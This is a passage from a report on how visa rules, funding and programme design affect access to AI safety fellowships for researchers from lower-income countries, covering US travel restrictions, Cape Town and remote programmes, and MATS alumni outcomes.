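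In August 2026, the government limited CPT to training that a degree requires of all its students, which would exclude almost any fellowship. Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge suspended that guidance on 17 November while the case continues. Students can use CPT for elective training for now, but the government may still win. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that federal agencies have also proposed substantial new fees for student work permission and are investigating alleged misuse of exchange visas at leading research institutions. The investigation could make universities and other sponsors more cautious about unusual visitors.

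Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, gives international applicants guidance on visas. Its *Visiting Fellowship* lasts three to six months and is for people who already work full-time on AI safety, not newcomers. The fellowship covers housing, travel and meals but normally pays no stipend, and fellows can't take part remotely. Visa guidance may be enough for a researcher whose employer pays their salary and can help with documents, but a newcomer from Accra would need more help.

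In Cape Town, fellows depend on visitor visas. The *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* did not sponsor visas but helped fellows extend them, according to a machine-written listing for its early 2026 round. It planned to take at least 30% of its fellows from South Africa. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, offers visa support letters for its fellowship in the city, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). Cape Town is therefore an alternative for some people who cannot get into the United States or Britain.

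### Who can enter the United States

The most severe barrier in December 2026 is a presidential order, Proclamation 10998, which has restricted visas by nationality since 1 January. It suspends visas fully for some countries and partially for others. Both kinds cover the J-1, with some exceptions. In this table, the full suspensions come from *19 Countries Whose Citizens Are Banned From Entering the US in 2027*, published in early December, and the partial ones from Vanguard's list of 30 November.

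| Region | Full suspension | Partial suspension |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Sierra Leone | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal, Togo |
| Central Africa | Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Republic of the Congo | Angola, Gabon |
| East and southern Africa | Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan | Burundi, Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| North Africa | Libya, Sudan | None |
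| Outside Africa | Afghanistan, Burma, Haiti, Iran, Laos, Syria, Yemen | A few countries, not listed here |

All 33 countries in the table are lower-income countries. The partial suspension covers exchange, student and visitor visas, so it restricts a would-be fellow almost as much as a full suspension. Someone who takes a course in Ibadan, Nigeria, and wins a place at MATS would ordinarily be unable to get a J-1 exchange visa to go to Berkeley. A graduate in Kenya, Ghana or South Africa can still apply for one.

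The exceptions mostly help people who already have links abroad. Permanent residents of the United States, people who held a valid visa before the proclamation took effect, and some dual nationals are exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Miss Universe 2026 Update* (2026) and Vanguard. A Nigerian who was already studying in Boston on a valid visa could still join CBAI. People who are not exempt may still apply and attend interviews, so they can pay the fees and wait for an appointment with little chance of getting a visa.

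An invitation from a large organisation does not guarantee entry. Zambia's contestant withdrew from Miss Universe, held in the US territory of Puerto Rico in November, and her national organisers blamed the restrictions.

Other American measures sound alarming but have less effect on fellows:

- **Visa bonds.** Consular officers can require some applicants for business or tourist visas to deposit $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. The bond does not apply to a J-1. It could stop someone from Ethiopia or Botswana who wanted to attend a conference or visit a possible mentor.
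- **The pause on immigrant visas.** In January 2026 the government stopped processing visas for permanent residence for people from 75 countries. A federal court struck the pause down in August, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country* reports. A J-1 is a temporary visa.
- **Fixed periods of stay.** The government wanted to replace open-ended permission to stay for the length of a programme with a fixed period, generally of up to four years. A federal judge threw the rule out on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*. Four years is far longer than any of these fellowships, so the rule would have mattered mainly to people on long degree courses.

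Taken together, the American and British rules leave three equally able graduates with quite different options:

| Graduate | MATS in Berkeley | A UK fellowship as a visitor | GovAI, with sponsorship | CBAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian in Sydney | Can apply for a J-1 | Normally no visa | Can apply for a work visa | Not without US work permission |
| Kenyan in Nairobi | Can apply for a J-1 | Must first get a visitor visa | Can apply for a work visa | Not without US work permission |
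| Nigerian in Lagos | J-1 suspended | Must first get a visitor visa | Can apply for a work visa | Not without US work permission |

MATS provides visa help for the United States, which Nigerians can rarely enter, but not for Britain, where such help might get them in. A Nigerian graduate would therefore benefit more from help with a British visa than from a larger stipend in Berkeley.

### The visa for the job afterwards

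A fellow who wants to stay and work in the United States will often need an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign employees. In September 2025, President Trump introduced a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B petitions. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) renewed the measure until 21 September 2027.

In autumn 2026, employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee because federal courts in Massachusetts and California had blocked it. The California ruling came on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. The government appealed on 9 October, and related cases are before two other appeal courts, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). The government intends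 to collect the fee if it wins, so employers still have to consider the risk when they hire. The fee equals the stipends of five MATS fellows, a very large sum for a small non-profit.

The $100,000 payment applies mainly to people outside the United States without an H-1B visa, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*. An employer would not owe it for someone already in the country who switches to an H-1B there. If the courts revived the payment, a fellow who found a job before leaving Berkeley could therefore cost $100,000 less to hire than an equally good fellow who had gone home to Nairobi.

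The home-residence rule could make the H-1B payment harder to avoid. A J-1 fellow subject to the rule cannot simply switch to an H-1B while in Berkeley, and after two years at home would be applying from abroad, where the payment applies. Someone subject to both rules might do better to look for a job in London.

A separate government proposal would charge employers $103,265 for each H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit on new visas. The public comment period closed on 24 September, and the fee was not in effect when the National Law Review reported on it in early October. The proposal would disadvantage companies relative to universities, which are generally exempt from the limit.

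### How unequal the burden is

The differences between nationalities go beyond the current restrictions. *Nature* published some figures in *Citizenship privilege harms science* (2024). Citizens of 132 of the 134 countries that the article classes as the global south need a visa to visit the United States, compared with 20 of 61 in the global north. Visas also cost people in poorer regions more, even before any allowance for their lower incomes:

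| Region | Average cost of a tourist visa | Equivalent in work for an average earner |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Asia | Almost $59 | 2 weeks |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $52 | 3 weeks |
| Western Europe | Less than $18 | Possibly under an hour |

These figures are for tourist visas to all destinations, not fellowship visas. They also exaggerate the burden on a typical applicant, since a software developer in Nairobi earns far more than the regional average. But the fees at Berkeley Lab are $370, about seven times the average for sub-Saharan Africa, and L's British visa cost more than ten times as much as that.

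Waits for visa appointments could be a bigger barrier than the fees. On 4 April 2024, the next visitor visa appointment was about six months away at the US consulate in New Delhi, about ten months away in Cotonou, Benin, and almost two years away in Bogotá. Waits change quickly, and consulates may see exchange visitors sooner than tourists, so these figures are not estimates of how long a J-1 applicant would wait in December 2026. But even a three-month wait would be too long for someone who gets an offer from MATS in November.

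No fellowship appears to publish how many of its selected fellows fail to get visas. Such a count would still miss people who saw their country on the list of suspensions and never applied.

Visa problems can exclude many researchers whom organisers have already selected. More than half of the African researchers invited to the 2018 Black in AI workshop in Montreal, part of the major AI conference NeurIPS, could not attend because officials had delayed or refused their visas, according to Kahn (2019), in *Tech Coalition Asks Governments to Ease Visa Rules for A.I. Experts*. The workshop was in Canada and much shorter than a fellowship, so the proportion does not carry over to MATS or Pivotal.

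In its *Recommendations*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, asks governments to process applications from skilled people faster and to stop judging them by nationality. The United States has since done the reverse. The advice to conference organisers is more useful to a fellowship. Organisers should contact the host country's officials well in advance, and applicants should explain their work in plain language, since a consular officer may not know the field's technical terms. For example, an invitation letter could describe "mechanistic interpretability" as studying how an AI model works inside.

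Fellowships could also make offers earlier to people who need visas. MATS allowed up to ten weeks to evaluate its Winter 2027 applications. If it assessed applicants who need visas first and sent their offers in mid-October, a fellow in Nairobi would have about 13 weeks to get a J-1 instead of nine. Selection would be less convenient, because mentors would have to commit to some fellows before they had seen all the applicants.

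## Regional and remote programmes

Applicants who cannot get into the United States or Britain may still be able to join a programme in their own region or online. Organisers have tried four main designs. A local bootcamp teaches people for about a week near where they live. A local fellowship gives them months of research time in their own region, usually with mentors abroad. A placement scheme helps them into an organisation in a hub, and a remote programme lets them stay at home throughout. Each design lowers some access barriers and leaves others in place:

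| Design | Barriers it lowers | Barriers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local bootcamp | Not knowing the field, lack of basic training, long flights | Money for the months afterwards, lack of research experience |
| Local fellowship with mentors abroad | American and British visas, lack of a mentor | Very few places, having to leave a job, few employers nearby |
| Placement in a hub organisation | Lack of contacts, references and access to employers | Visas, moving abroad, strong competition |
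| Remote programme | Visas, flights, having to resign | Poor internet, often no pay, little informal contact with colleagues |

### Condor Camp, a week near home

Condor Camp is a residential introduction to AI safety for university students. Its organisers, the Condor Initiative, held three camps in Brazil and an ML4Good bootcamp for Latin American students. They then asked for $25,000 on Manifund for a camp in South Africa, to which they had already committed $50,000 of their own.

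The organisers planned seven full days for 22 students. The programme combined lectures on technical safety and governance with career workshops, short student talks and practical exercises with help from the speakers. The organisers wanted talented students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear way into it, and they designed the selection to favour people new to the field.

The plan also called for a local group, AI Safety Cape Town, to stay in touch with the students after the camp, when interest tends to fade, and encourage them to apply for something within 6 to 12 months. The organisers set aside $8,000 for students' own projects, or about $360 each if split equally.

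The camp took place in November 2024 with 24 participants. The organisers reported spending $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant, although the items they listed add up to roughly $66,400. The largest item was venue and catering, at $37,853. Travel cost $10,955, and a small sum went to visa agents, so holding the camp in the region did not completely remove the need for visas. The list includes no grants for students' projects, which the organisers may have dropped from the plan or paid for separately.

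Participants answered a survey about barriers at the start and end of the week-long camp. The number worried about their lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, probably because participants had learned how much unpaid preparation usually comes before a paid position.

A bootcamp costs less per person than a fellowship, but more per person per week. The Cape Town fellowship described below cost about $20,500 per fellow for three months, or nearly $1,600 a week, including a stipend. Condor Camp cost about $2,540 per participant for one week and paid no stipend. Flights cost the same however long people stay, and a conference venue costs more per night than a rented room. The main advantage of a bootcamp is that it reaches 24 people for the price of about three fellowships.

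### The Cape Town fellowship

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with one another and with people without causing harm. Fellows could also study "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over more of what they do.

Four organisations ran the programme. AI Safety South Africa handled operations. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, chose the research direction, found mentors and contributed money. The University of Cape Town provided an institutional base through its AI Initiative. PIBBSS advised on operations, and AI Safety South Africa borrowed much of PIBBSS's method for running a fellowship.

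The UCT AI Initiative's *Cooperative Research AI Fellowship* (2025) advertised 12 places, with flights from anywhere in the world, accommodation and $3,000 a month. It was open to people at any career stage, from outstanding undergraduates to professors. At that point the organisers did not have the money for all 12 places, and their appeal on Manifund reported funding for six fellows and room for up to nine more. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $30,000, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers raised a further $35,000, though it was likely to waive this condition. The combined $130,000 would cover six fellows at $20,500 each.

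The appeal broke the cost down by percentage. In dollars, each fellow's share comes to roughly this:

| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsorship (a fee to the body that holds the grants) | 8% | $1,640 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
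| Other overheads | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing power | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

The Cape Town organisers expected to spend $20,500 per fellow in total, including the stipend, room, flight and a share of staff costs. MATS's Winter 2027 stipend alone is $19,200. Much of the difference in cost between the two programmes comes from the stipend, since Cape Town's was less than half that amount. Even MATS's smaller autumn 2026 stipend of $12,500 was about a third more than a Cape Town fellow received.

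The programme also used resources that the $20,500 does not cover. That sum includes nothing for the mentors, who were mostly employed elsewhere. The computing budget was far smaller than the $20,000 that MATS has offered, but the cloud company Lambda donated extra computing power. These contributions make the programme cheap for a funder, but a second or third programme in the region could not count on them.

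### Who got the ten places

More than 1,000 people applied to the Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town. The organisers took ten fellows, or about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Filling all 15 places would have raised the rate to at most about 1.5%. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026. The two pools may have differed in quality, so the rates do not show which programme set the higher standard, but an applicant in Johannesburg could not assume that the Cape Town fellowship would be easier to get into. If each applicant spent only two hours on the form, together they spent about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

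The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The foundation does not say how many came from each country, but if each fellow counts towards only one, at most three were South African. The organisers had planned for at least 30% of fellows to be South African, a target they met only if there were exactly three. At most four fellows came from South Africa and Sudan combined. Between five and seven came from the five countries that are lower-income by the World Bank's classes.

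The fellowship therefore did more for lower-income countries in general than for Africa. This follows from its aims, which were to give African researchers a way into the field, offer a base to foreigners who have trouble with American or British visas, and build an international network around Cape Town. These aims might be fairly easy to meet together with 15 places, but with ten, every place for someone from Oxford or Stanford, which the appeal mentions as sources of applicants, was one fewer for someone from Lusaka.

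An all-African cohort would have had drawbacks too. Foreign fellows bring contacts that local researchers lack, and they may help persuade well-known mentors to take part. The fellowship was also valuable to some of the foreigners for the reason the organisers gave. A researcher who holds only a Sudanese passport, for example, has almost no chance of getting a visa for a fellowship in Berkeley.

### Supervision from abroad and the work it produced

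The programme began with a retreat outside the city. Fellows then had support much like that at MATS. Research managers in Cape Town helped with their projects and careers, and mentors supervised their research. The foundation names eight mentors, from Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, none of them listed at an African institution. A fellow in Cape Town could therefore get a reference from a researcher at MIT without a US visa.

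One project, a website called Habermolt, shows how the division of labour worked. Two fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, built it with three co-authors: Claude Formanek, a research manager in Cape Town, and two of the programme's mentors, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views and debates on their behalf. The agents write possible consensus statements and rank them, and users can correct anything their agent has said.

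Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tested whether the agents represented their users' separate views. They measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. The agents may have been writing what the underlying language model tends to produce about a subject rather than what their users think. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

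Longer notes about a user did not make that user's opinions more distinctive either. An agent sent unsupervised to a public consultation may therefore have detailed notes on its user and still produce the standard answer. The fellows had a working site, 159 agents and a preprint (a paper released before peer review) by the end of May, about a month after the programme finished.

Another fellow, Akash Kundu, studied whether AI models cooperate more when they believe they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) credits a "Cooperative AI Summer Fellowship" with supporting Kundu. This is probably the Cape Town programme, since it ran through the southern summer, Kundu presented the same subject there, and the paper's acknowledgements also name Vincent Conitzer, one of the programme's mentors. Other fellows studied when an AI agent should share private information and how to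 train models to cooperate more.

On 27 March the fellows presented their projects at Stellenbosch University, east of Cape Town, in a workshop with its Policy Innovation Lab. Gray Manicom, a researcher at the lab, spoke about using mechanistic interpretability to adapt AI models to African settings. More than 80 guests came to the closing event at UCT, and AI Safety South Africa's *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship Closing Showcase* advertised a live stream for people who could not attend.

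Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, called the outcomes "phenomenal", but organisers usually rate their own programmes highly. The papers are better evidence that a first attempt, far from any hub, could produce research at a normal pace. They do not show how the same ten people would have done elsewhere. Some would probably have found a place on another programme, since this one accepted only about 1% of applicants.

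### What comes next in Cape Town

The foundation did not mention a second round in its closing announcement. PIBBSS has announced a separate fellowship in the city for about 20 researchers, scheduled from November 2026 to February 2027. It offers the same $3,000 a month with accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS held its previous round in London that summer, so an established programme is moving a round to a middle-income country.

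PIBBSS's move does not automatically help beginners from the region. It mainly wants people who have or are working towards a doctorate, in fields such as neuroscience, ecology and philosophy, though it welcomes others with comparable research experience. It accepts applicants from all countries, and its announcement reserves no places for Africans. A doctoral student in mathematics at UCT could benefit a great deal, since the fellowship would be close to home and PIBBSS values unusual backgrounds. A 22-year-old with a computer science degree and no publications would probably need other preparation first.

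### Placement in a hub organisation

Placement schemes, such as Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, try to get people from lower-income countries into established organisations, where they can earn references from people other employers know. Participants in the South African Condor Camp later applied to Impact Academy, among other places.

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), an organisation that supports Black researchers in the field, offers lighter support. In its funding appeal on Manifund, it promised its fellows continued help finding research grants, first jobs, and places at MATS, PIBBSS, Astra, SPAR and ERA. It planned to review their applications and introduce them to researchers and hiring managers, which would help with the barrier that the former editor considered hardest to overcome alone.

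An introduction does not guarantee a placement, because the receiving organisation still decides whom to take and the applicant still needs permission to enter the country. A Nigerian applicant would benefit more from an introduction to GovAI, which can sponsor a work visa, or to a mentor willing to supervise remotely, than from one in Berkeley. A placement organiser therefore has to know which employers have vacancies and which nationalities each can take.

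Placement could also cause brain drain. If the best graduates leave Nairobi for London, local students lose people who could have taught them. Cecil Abungu's career shows that leaving need not have this effect. He took a law degree at Strathmore University in Nairobi and a master's at Harvard, and is studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. He is also a research affiliate at LawAI and coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI governance organisation in Kenya that trains African researchers. His time in Britain and the United States presumably gave him knowledge and contacts that now help people at home. One career can't show how often this happens, and this one is a favourable example because he was chosen for running an African programme.

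### Remote fellowships: ILINA and BASE

ILINA runs a Junior Research Fellowship for early-career Africans. According to the *Junior Research Fellowship*, a machine-written listing, fellows in the 2026 round would attend weekly seminars from April to June, then spend at least 20 hours a week on a research project from August to November. The work is remote, with occasional in-person meetings, and fellows receive mentoring and a $5,000 scholarship.

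Applicants needed to have an undergraduate degree or be due to finish one by August. The governance track required a background in social science or the humanities, and the technical track required the ability to program in Python. These requirements are lower than those of a fellowship that expects experience in AI safety research, and the seminars give newcomers time to learn the subject before they choose a project.

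The ILINA scholarship is small by Berkeley standards. It pays $5,000 for about 350 hours of project work, at 20 hours a week from August to November. That is around $14 an hour, not counting the seminars, compared with $40 an hour for MATS's Winter 2027 stipend. But over those four months the scholarship comes to $1,250 a month, while the hypothetical developer in Nairobi earns about $770. She could earn more than her salary for half the hours, and she would not have to resign if her employer let her work part-time.

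In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA asked for money to raise each fellow's payment to $12,000 and to help fellows travel to conferences and work together in person. At the same workload, the new payment would be about $34 an hour, close to what MATS pays. The appeal was $79,950 short of its goal.

The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven research areas that fellows on the governance track could choose from. Three directly concern Africa or the global south: how African governments should regulate AI, how European Union law may influence poorer countries, and which harms from advanced AI are specific to those countries. The other four, such as legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, are not specific to any region.

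The choice between a local and a general topic can affect a fellow's career. Someone in Kenya may already know how its ministries work and whom to interview, so a local topic uses an advantage that few people in Berkeley have. It could also be more useful to a government that has to write a policy. But a selector at a hub might consider the work "distant", the label used for some experience in the MATS scoring system in summer 2026. A project on whistleblowers is easier to present to both governments and selectors. ILINA asks for one that identifies a specific unresolved question, explains why earlier research has not answered it and shows who would receive protection. A fellow who did all three would also have a strong writing sample for GovAI.

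The "5.0" in the document's title suggests that ILINA has reached its fifth round, which would make it one of the longer-lived regional programmes. It probably had help from a larger funder. Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the field's training, recommended a $294,000 grant to Abungu for a research fellowship across English-speaking Africa. That fellowship was for recent graduates and undergraduates near the end of their degrees, and it covered effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. ILINA now focuses more specifically on AI.

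BASE runs a remote fellowship for Black people interested in AI safety, governance or security. The part-time autumn 2026 round was due to last 13 weeks, from September to December. Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) invites students, researchers and professionals in many fields. It mentions both the Black and African diaspora and people worldwide, so residents of Africa are presumably eligible.

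BASE selects applicants much as MATS does, but on a smaller scale. Applicants first describe their education, work and interests. Those who pass take a coding test or, on non-technical tracks, a written work test. They then apply to mentors' projects, mentors choose the people they want, and BASE makes the final offers. Because the programme is part-time, applicants must also explain how they will fit it around their other commitments.

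The BASE listing describes mentoring, training and contacts but mentions no stipend. SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which are also part-time and remote, do not pay participants. AI Safety Camp moved online, so participants no longer need to fly or get a visa. A student whose parents pay the rent may find any of these programmes easier to join than a fully funded place in California, but someone who already works evenings to support relatives may find 13 unpaid weeks impossible. ILINA's scholarship removes that financial barrier.

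BASE also wants to teach technical skills to people who lack money, a strong technical education or computing power. It proposed two courses in a funding appeal on Manifund, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*. Both would be based on ARENA, a widely used curriculum for technical safety research. One would last 12 weeks, with remote weekend classes for up to 20 people. The other would consist of 12 weeks of training and a four-week project, and would combine online lessons with some in-person teaching. The appeal is not evidence that either course took place.

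### What is lost without a shared office

Remote fellows can have a weekly call with a mentor, but they miss the conversations in between. When an experiment fails, a fellow in an office can ask the person at the next desk, while a remote fellow may wait days for the next call or spend hours writing a message that explains the problem. Shy people probably suffer most, because they have to decide to contact colleagues they would otherwise meet at lunch.

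Sharing an office also helps people decide whom to work with later, as the founders of Apollo found at MATS. People learn much less from a weekly video call about whether a colleague is reliable or pleasant under pressure.

ILINA and BASE both accept remote work because it lets them reach people in many countries at once, but neither seems to consider it ideal. ILINA holds occasional meetings and has asked for money so that fellows can travel and work side by side. BASE planned to teach one of its courses partly online and partly in person.

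It is hard to measure how much fellows lose by working remotely, because people who choose remote programmes differ from those who can leave home for three months. The remote fellows in MATS's 2024 extension had already spent ten weeks together in Berkeley, and MARS starts with a week in person. Meeting in person before working remotely may keep much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. A regional version could hold that first week in Nairobi or São Paulo, sparing most fellows a trip to Britain.

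Remote work also moves some costs from the programme to the fellow. An office provides a desk, electricity, a good internet connection and often lunch. At home, the fellow pays for mobile data and works around power cuts. A programme could cover these costs, or rent a few desks in a shared workspace, for much less than the price of an intercontinental flight.

### Small cohorts and short grants

The Cape Town organisers considered cohort size their most urgent risk. They thought six fellows were too few to provide the network that people usually get from a fellowship, and wanted 12 to 15. Larger cohorts do allow many more connections. Six people can form 15 pairs, the ten who eventually took part could form 45, and 15 people can form 105. A large MATS round of 120 fellows has 7,140 possible pairs, although nobody there gets to know everyone.

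The organisers also had only about three months to raise money for additional fellows, while they were still choosing people, because applications were due around the end of September 2025 and the fellowship began in January. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later contributed, but there were still fewer fellows than the 12 places UCT had advertised. The eleventh- or twelfth-ranked applicant may have lost a place because a grant did not arrive in time.

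AI Safety South Africa also received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute for research on how to evaluate AI systems. Such grants help keep staff employed between fellowships, but the second pays for research rather than for running fellowships. Small teams are also easily disrupted. One of Condor Camp's organisers left while the South African camp was being prepared, and local collaborators had to take on more of the operations.

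Short-term funding also affects rejected applicants. Someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS can apply again within months, but those who narrowly missed one at Cape Town in 2025 had no announced second round to prepare for. Three years of promised funding would give rejected applicants a reason to improve their research between rounds, and would let the organisers start looking for new mentors before the previous fellows had left.

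### Few senior researchers and few jobs

Regional programmes have to get much of their expertise from abroad. Condor planned for four speakers from abroad and two from South Africa, and the mentors the Cooperative AI Foundation names for Cape Town worked mainly in North America and Europe. Mentors from abroad can supervise a project well, but they are still thousands of kilometres away when it ends, and most will supervise someone else the following year.

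Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina to run a six-month scholarship at the University of Buenos Aires' Institute of Computer Science, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*. The scheme planned to pair students with established researchers at the university and to encourage safety research there. A professor who becomes interested in AI safety can teach it for decades and offer students doctorates at the same university, though these researchers may have known less about the subject than someone at Google DeepMind. The grant notice describes only the plan, not how many students took part or whether the professors continued.

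Cape Town may slowly develop its own mentors. Claude Formanek was a doctoral student at UCT when he joined the fellowship as a research manager, and he has now co-written a paper with two of its fellows. With a few more people like him, a later round would depend less on video calls with mentors in Boston and Toronto.

Jobs are a harder problem, because fellowship organisers cannot create many of them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found meaningful national activity in only five African countries: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute of the kind that employs many researchers in Britain. The paper proposes an African institute, which would help, but fellows need an income as soon as they finish.

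Universities are the most likely local employers. The Cape Town organisers reported growing demand for AI safety researchers at UCT, the University of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and told applicants that the fellowship could lead to a position at UCT's African hub for AI safety. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists planned honours courses, which would need teachers, as well as workshops on testing AI systems and further fellowships.

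Gathoni Ireri, who has a psychology degree from USIU-Africa in Nairobi, studies how policy could reduce manipulation by AI systems. She does this work as a junior research scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at UCT's AI Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. Both organisations also help to run fellowships, so at least some of the local jobs for people trained by these programmes are with those that train them.

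## Whether the programmes bring in people who would not otherwise have entered the field

The organisers of regional programmes hope to widen the pool of people who are able and willing to do AI safety research. This hope involves five separate claims, and a programme can do well on one and badly on another.

| Claim | Figures that would test it | Why the figures could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More people from lower-income countries apply | Applicants by country of residence, round by round | Applications may be rising everywhere as the field becomes better known |
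| More of them get in | Offers by country of residence | Places may go to people who had several other options |
| More of them finish | Completions by country of residence | Finishing a course is much easier than finding work afterwards |
| More of them are still in the field years later | Jobs and research after two years or more | Programmes lose touch with people who leave the field |
| More are in the field than would have entered anyway | The same figures for similar people who did not take part | Truly similar people are hard to find |

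Country of residence is a better measure than nationality, because a Kenyan finishing a doctorate in Boston faces few of the barriers that a graduate in Nairobi does. At least five of the ten fellows in the Cape Town fellowship came from lower-income countries, which is some evidence about admission. There is much less evidence about the later claims, and hardly any of it distinguishes between countries.

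### How to calculate what a programme adds

A programme's counterfactual effect on a participant is a difference between two probabilities:

counterfactual effect = chance of working in the field with the programme − chance of working in it without the programme

Suppose a fellowship in Berkeley picks 100 people who have already published safety research. Two years later 80 of them work in the field, but 70 would have found such work anyway, so the fellowship added 10 people. A fellowship in Accra picks 100 recent graduates who have no contacts in the field. Only 30 of them work in it two years later, but just five would have managed that alone, so this fellowship added 25. These numbers are invented, unlike the $20,500 per fellow that the Cape Town organisers expected to spend.

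| | Berkeley | Accra |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | 100 |
| In the field after two years | 80 | 30 |
| Would have been there anyway | 70 | 5 |
| Added researchers | 10 | 25 |
| Average counterfactual effect | 10 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Cost per added researcher | $205,000 | $82,000 |

The Berkeley fellowship has a far better placement record but adds fewer than half as many researchers to the field. This result depends on the third row, which nobody can observe directly because we can't see what fellows would have done if they had stayed at home.

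A real regional programme may be more like the Berkeley example than the Accra one. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the Cape Town organisers' appeal, mentions African applicants with papers at leading machine-learning venues. If the ten places went mainly to people like that, several of the fellows would probably have entered the field anyway.

The formula also counts only whether someone enters the field, although a programme may bring them in sooner. A person who starts in 2027 instead of 2030 adds three years of research, but a count taken in 2032 would show no effect.

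New researchers can also displace other people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations are extremely selective because they lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones. If a laboratory can supervise only one new person, a fellow from Nairobi who gets the job may take it from a graduate in London. The programme has then changed the fellow's career, but the field has no more researchers than it would have had otherwise. The field could still gain if the fellow is better at the job.

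### What MATS alumni report

The 2024 survey that asked MATS alumni about stipends had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Alumni who didn't respond could change almost any result. For example, if 80% of respondents were working in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the others were, to 91%, if all of them were. It would probably be below 80%, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer, but the survey alone can't show how far below.

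MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The unsigned website that analyses MATS's applicant data also covers this survey. It gives no response rate, but breaks down the results for 106 respondents by round. Of these, about 64% had published since the programme, about a third had a paper at a top conference, and 46% had received funding.

The employment results are hard to use because the website's table and text disagree. According to the table, about 95% of respondents worked for an AI safety organisation and 81% for a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. These categories can overlap, since such companies have safety teams. But the text gives the share working at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", and the page doesn't explain the difference. MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension was less favourable,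 finding some alumni out of work.

Publications allow a rough check on whether successful alumni were more likely to answer. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a separate record of fellows' papers, which does not depend on their replying to a survey. Combining the main programme and extension for each round gives this comparison:

| Round | Survey respondents with a publication | Fellows in the record with a publication |
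|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

The round 5 results seem to show the expected bias, with only successful fellows replying, although ten people is a very small sample. In rounds 6 and 7, respondents had published about as often as fellows overall. But the publication record appears to be more recent than the survey, which gave fellows more time to publish. That probably explains much of the gap in round 8, whose members had only just finished the main programme when MATS sent the survey. Respondents may therefore have been somewhat ahead of their colleagues at the time, but they do not seem to have been a tiny, exceptional minority.

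The publication rate also depends on what counts as a publication. MATS found that 75% of fellows in its 2024 extension had published results in some form, including blog posts and code. Conferences had accepted work from 57% of those who published, or about 43% of all the fellows.

Differences in publication rates are also easy to mistake for effects of a programme. In rounds 5 to 8, 75% of the fellows whose latest stage was an extension had published, compared with 59% of those whose latest stage was the main programme. The extra months of paid research presumably explain some of this gap, but extensions go to fellows with strong projects, many of whom would have published anyway. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

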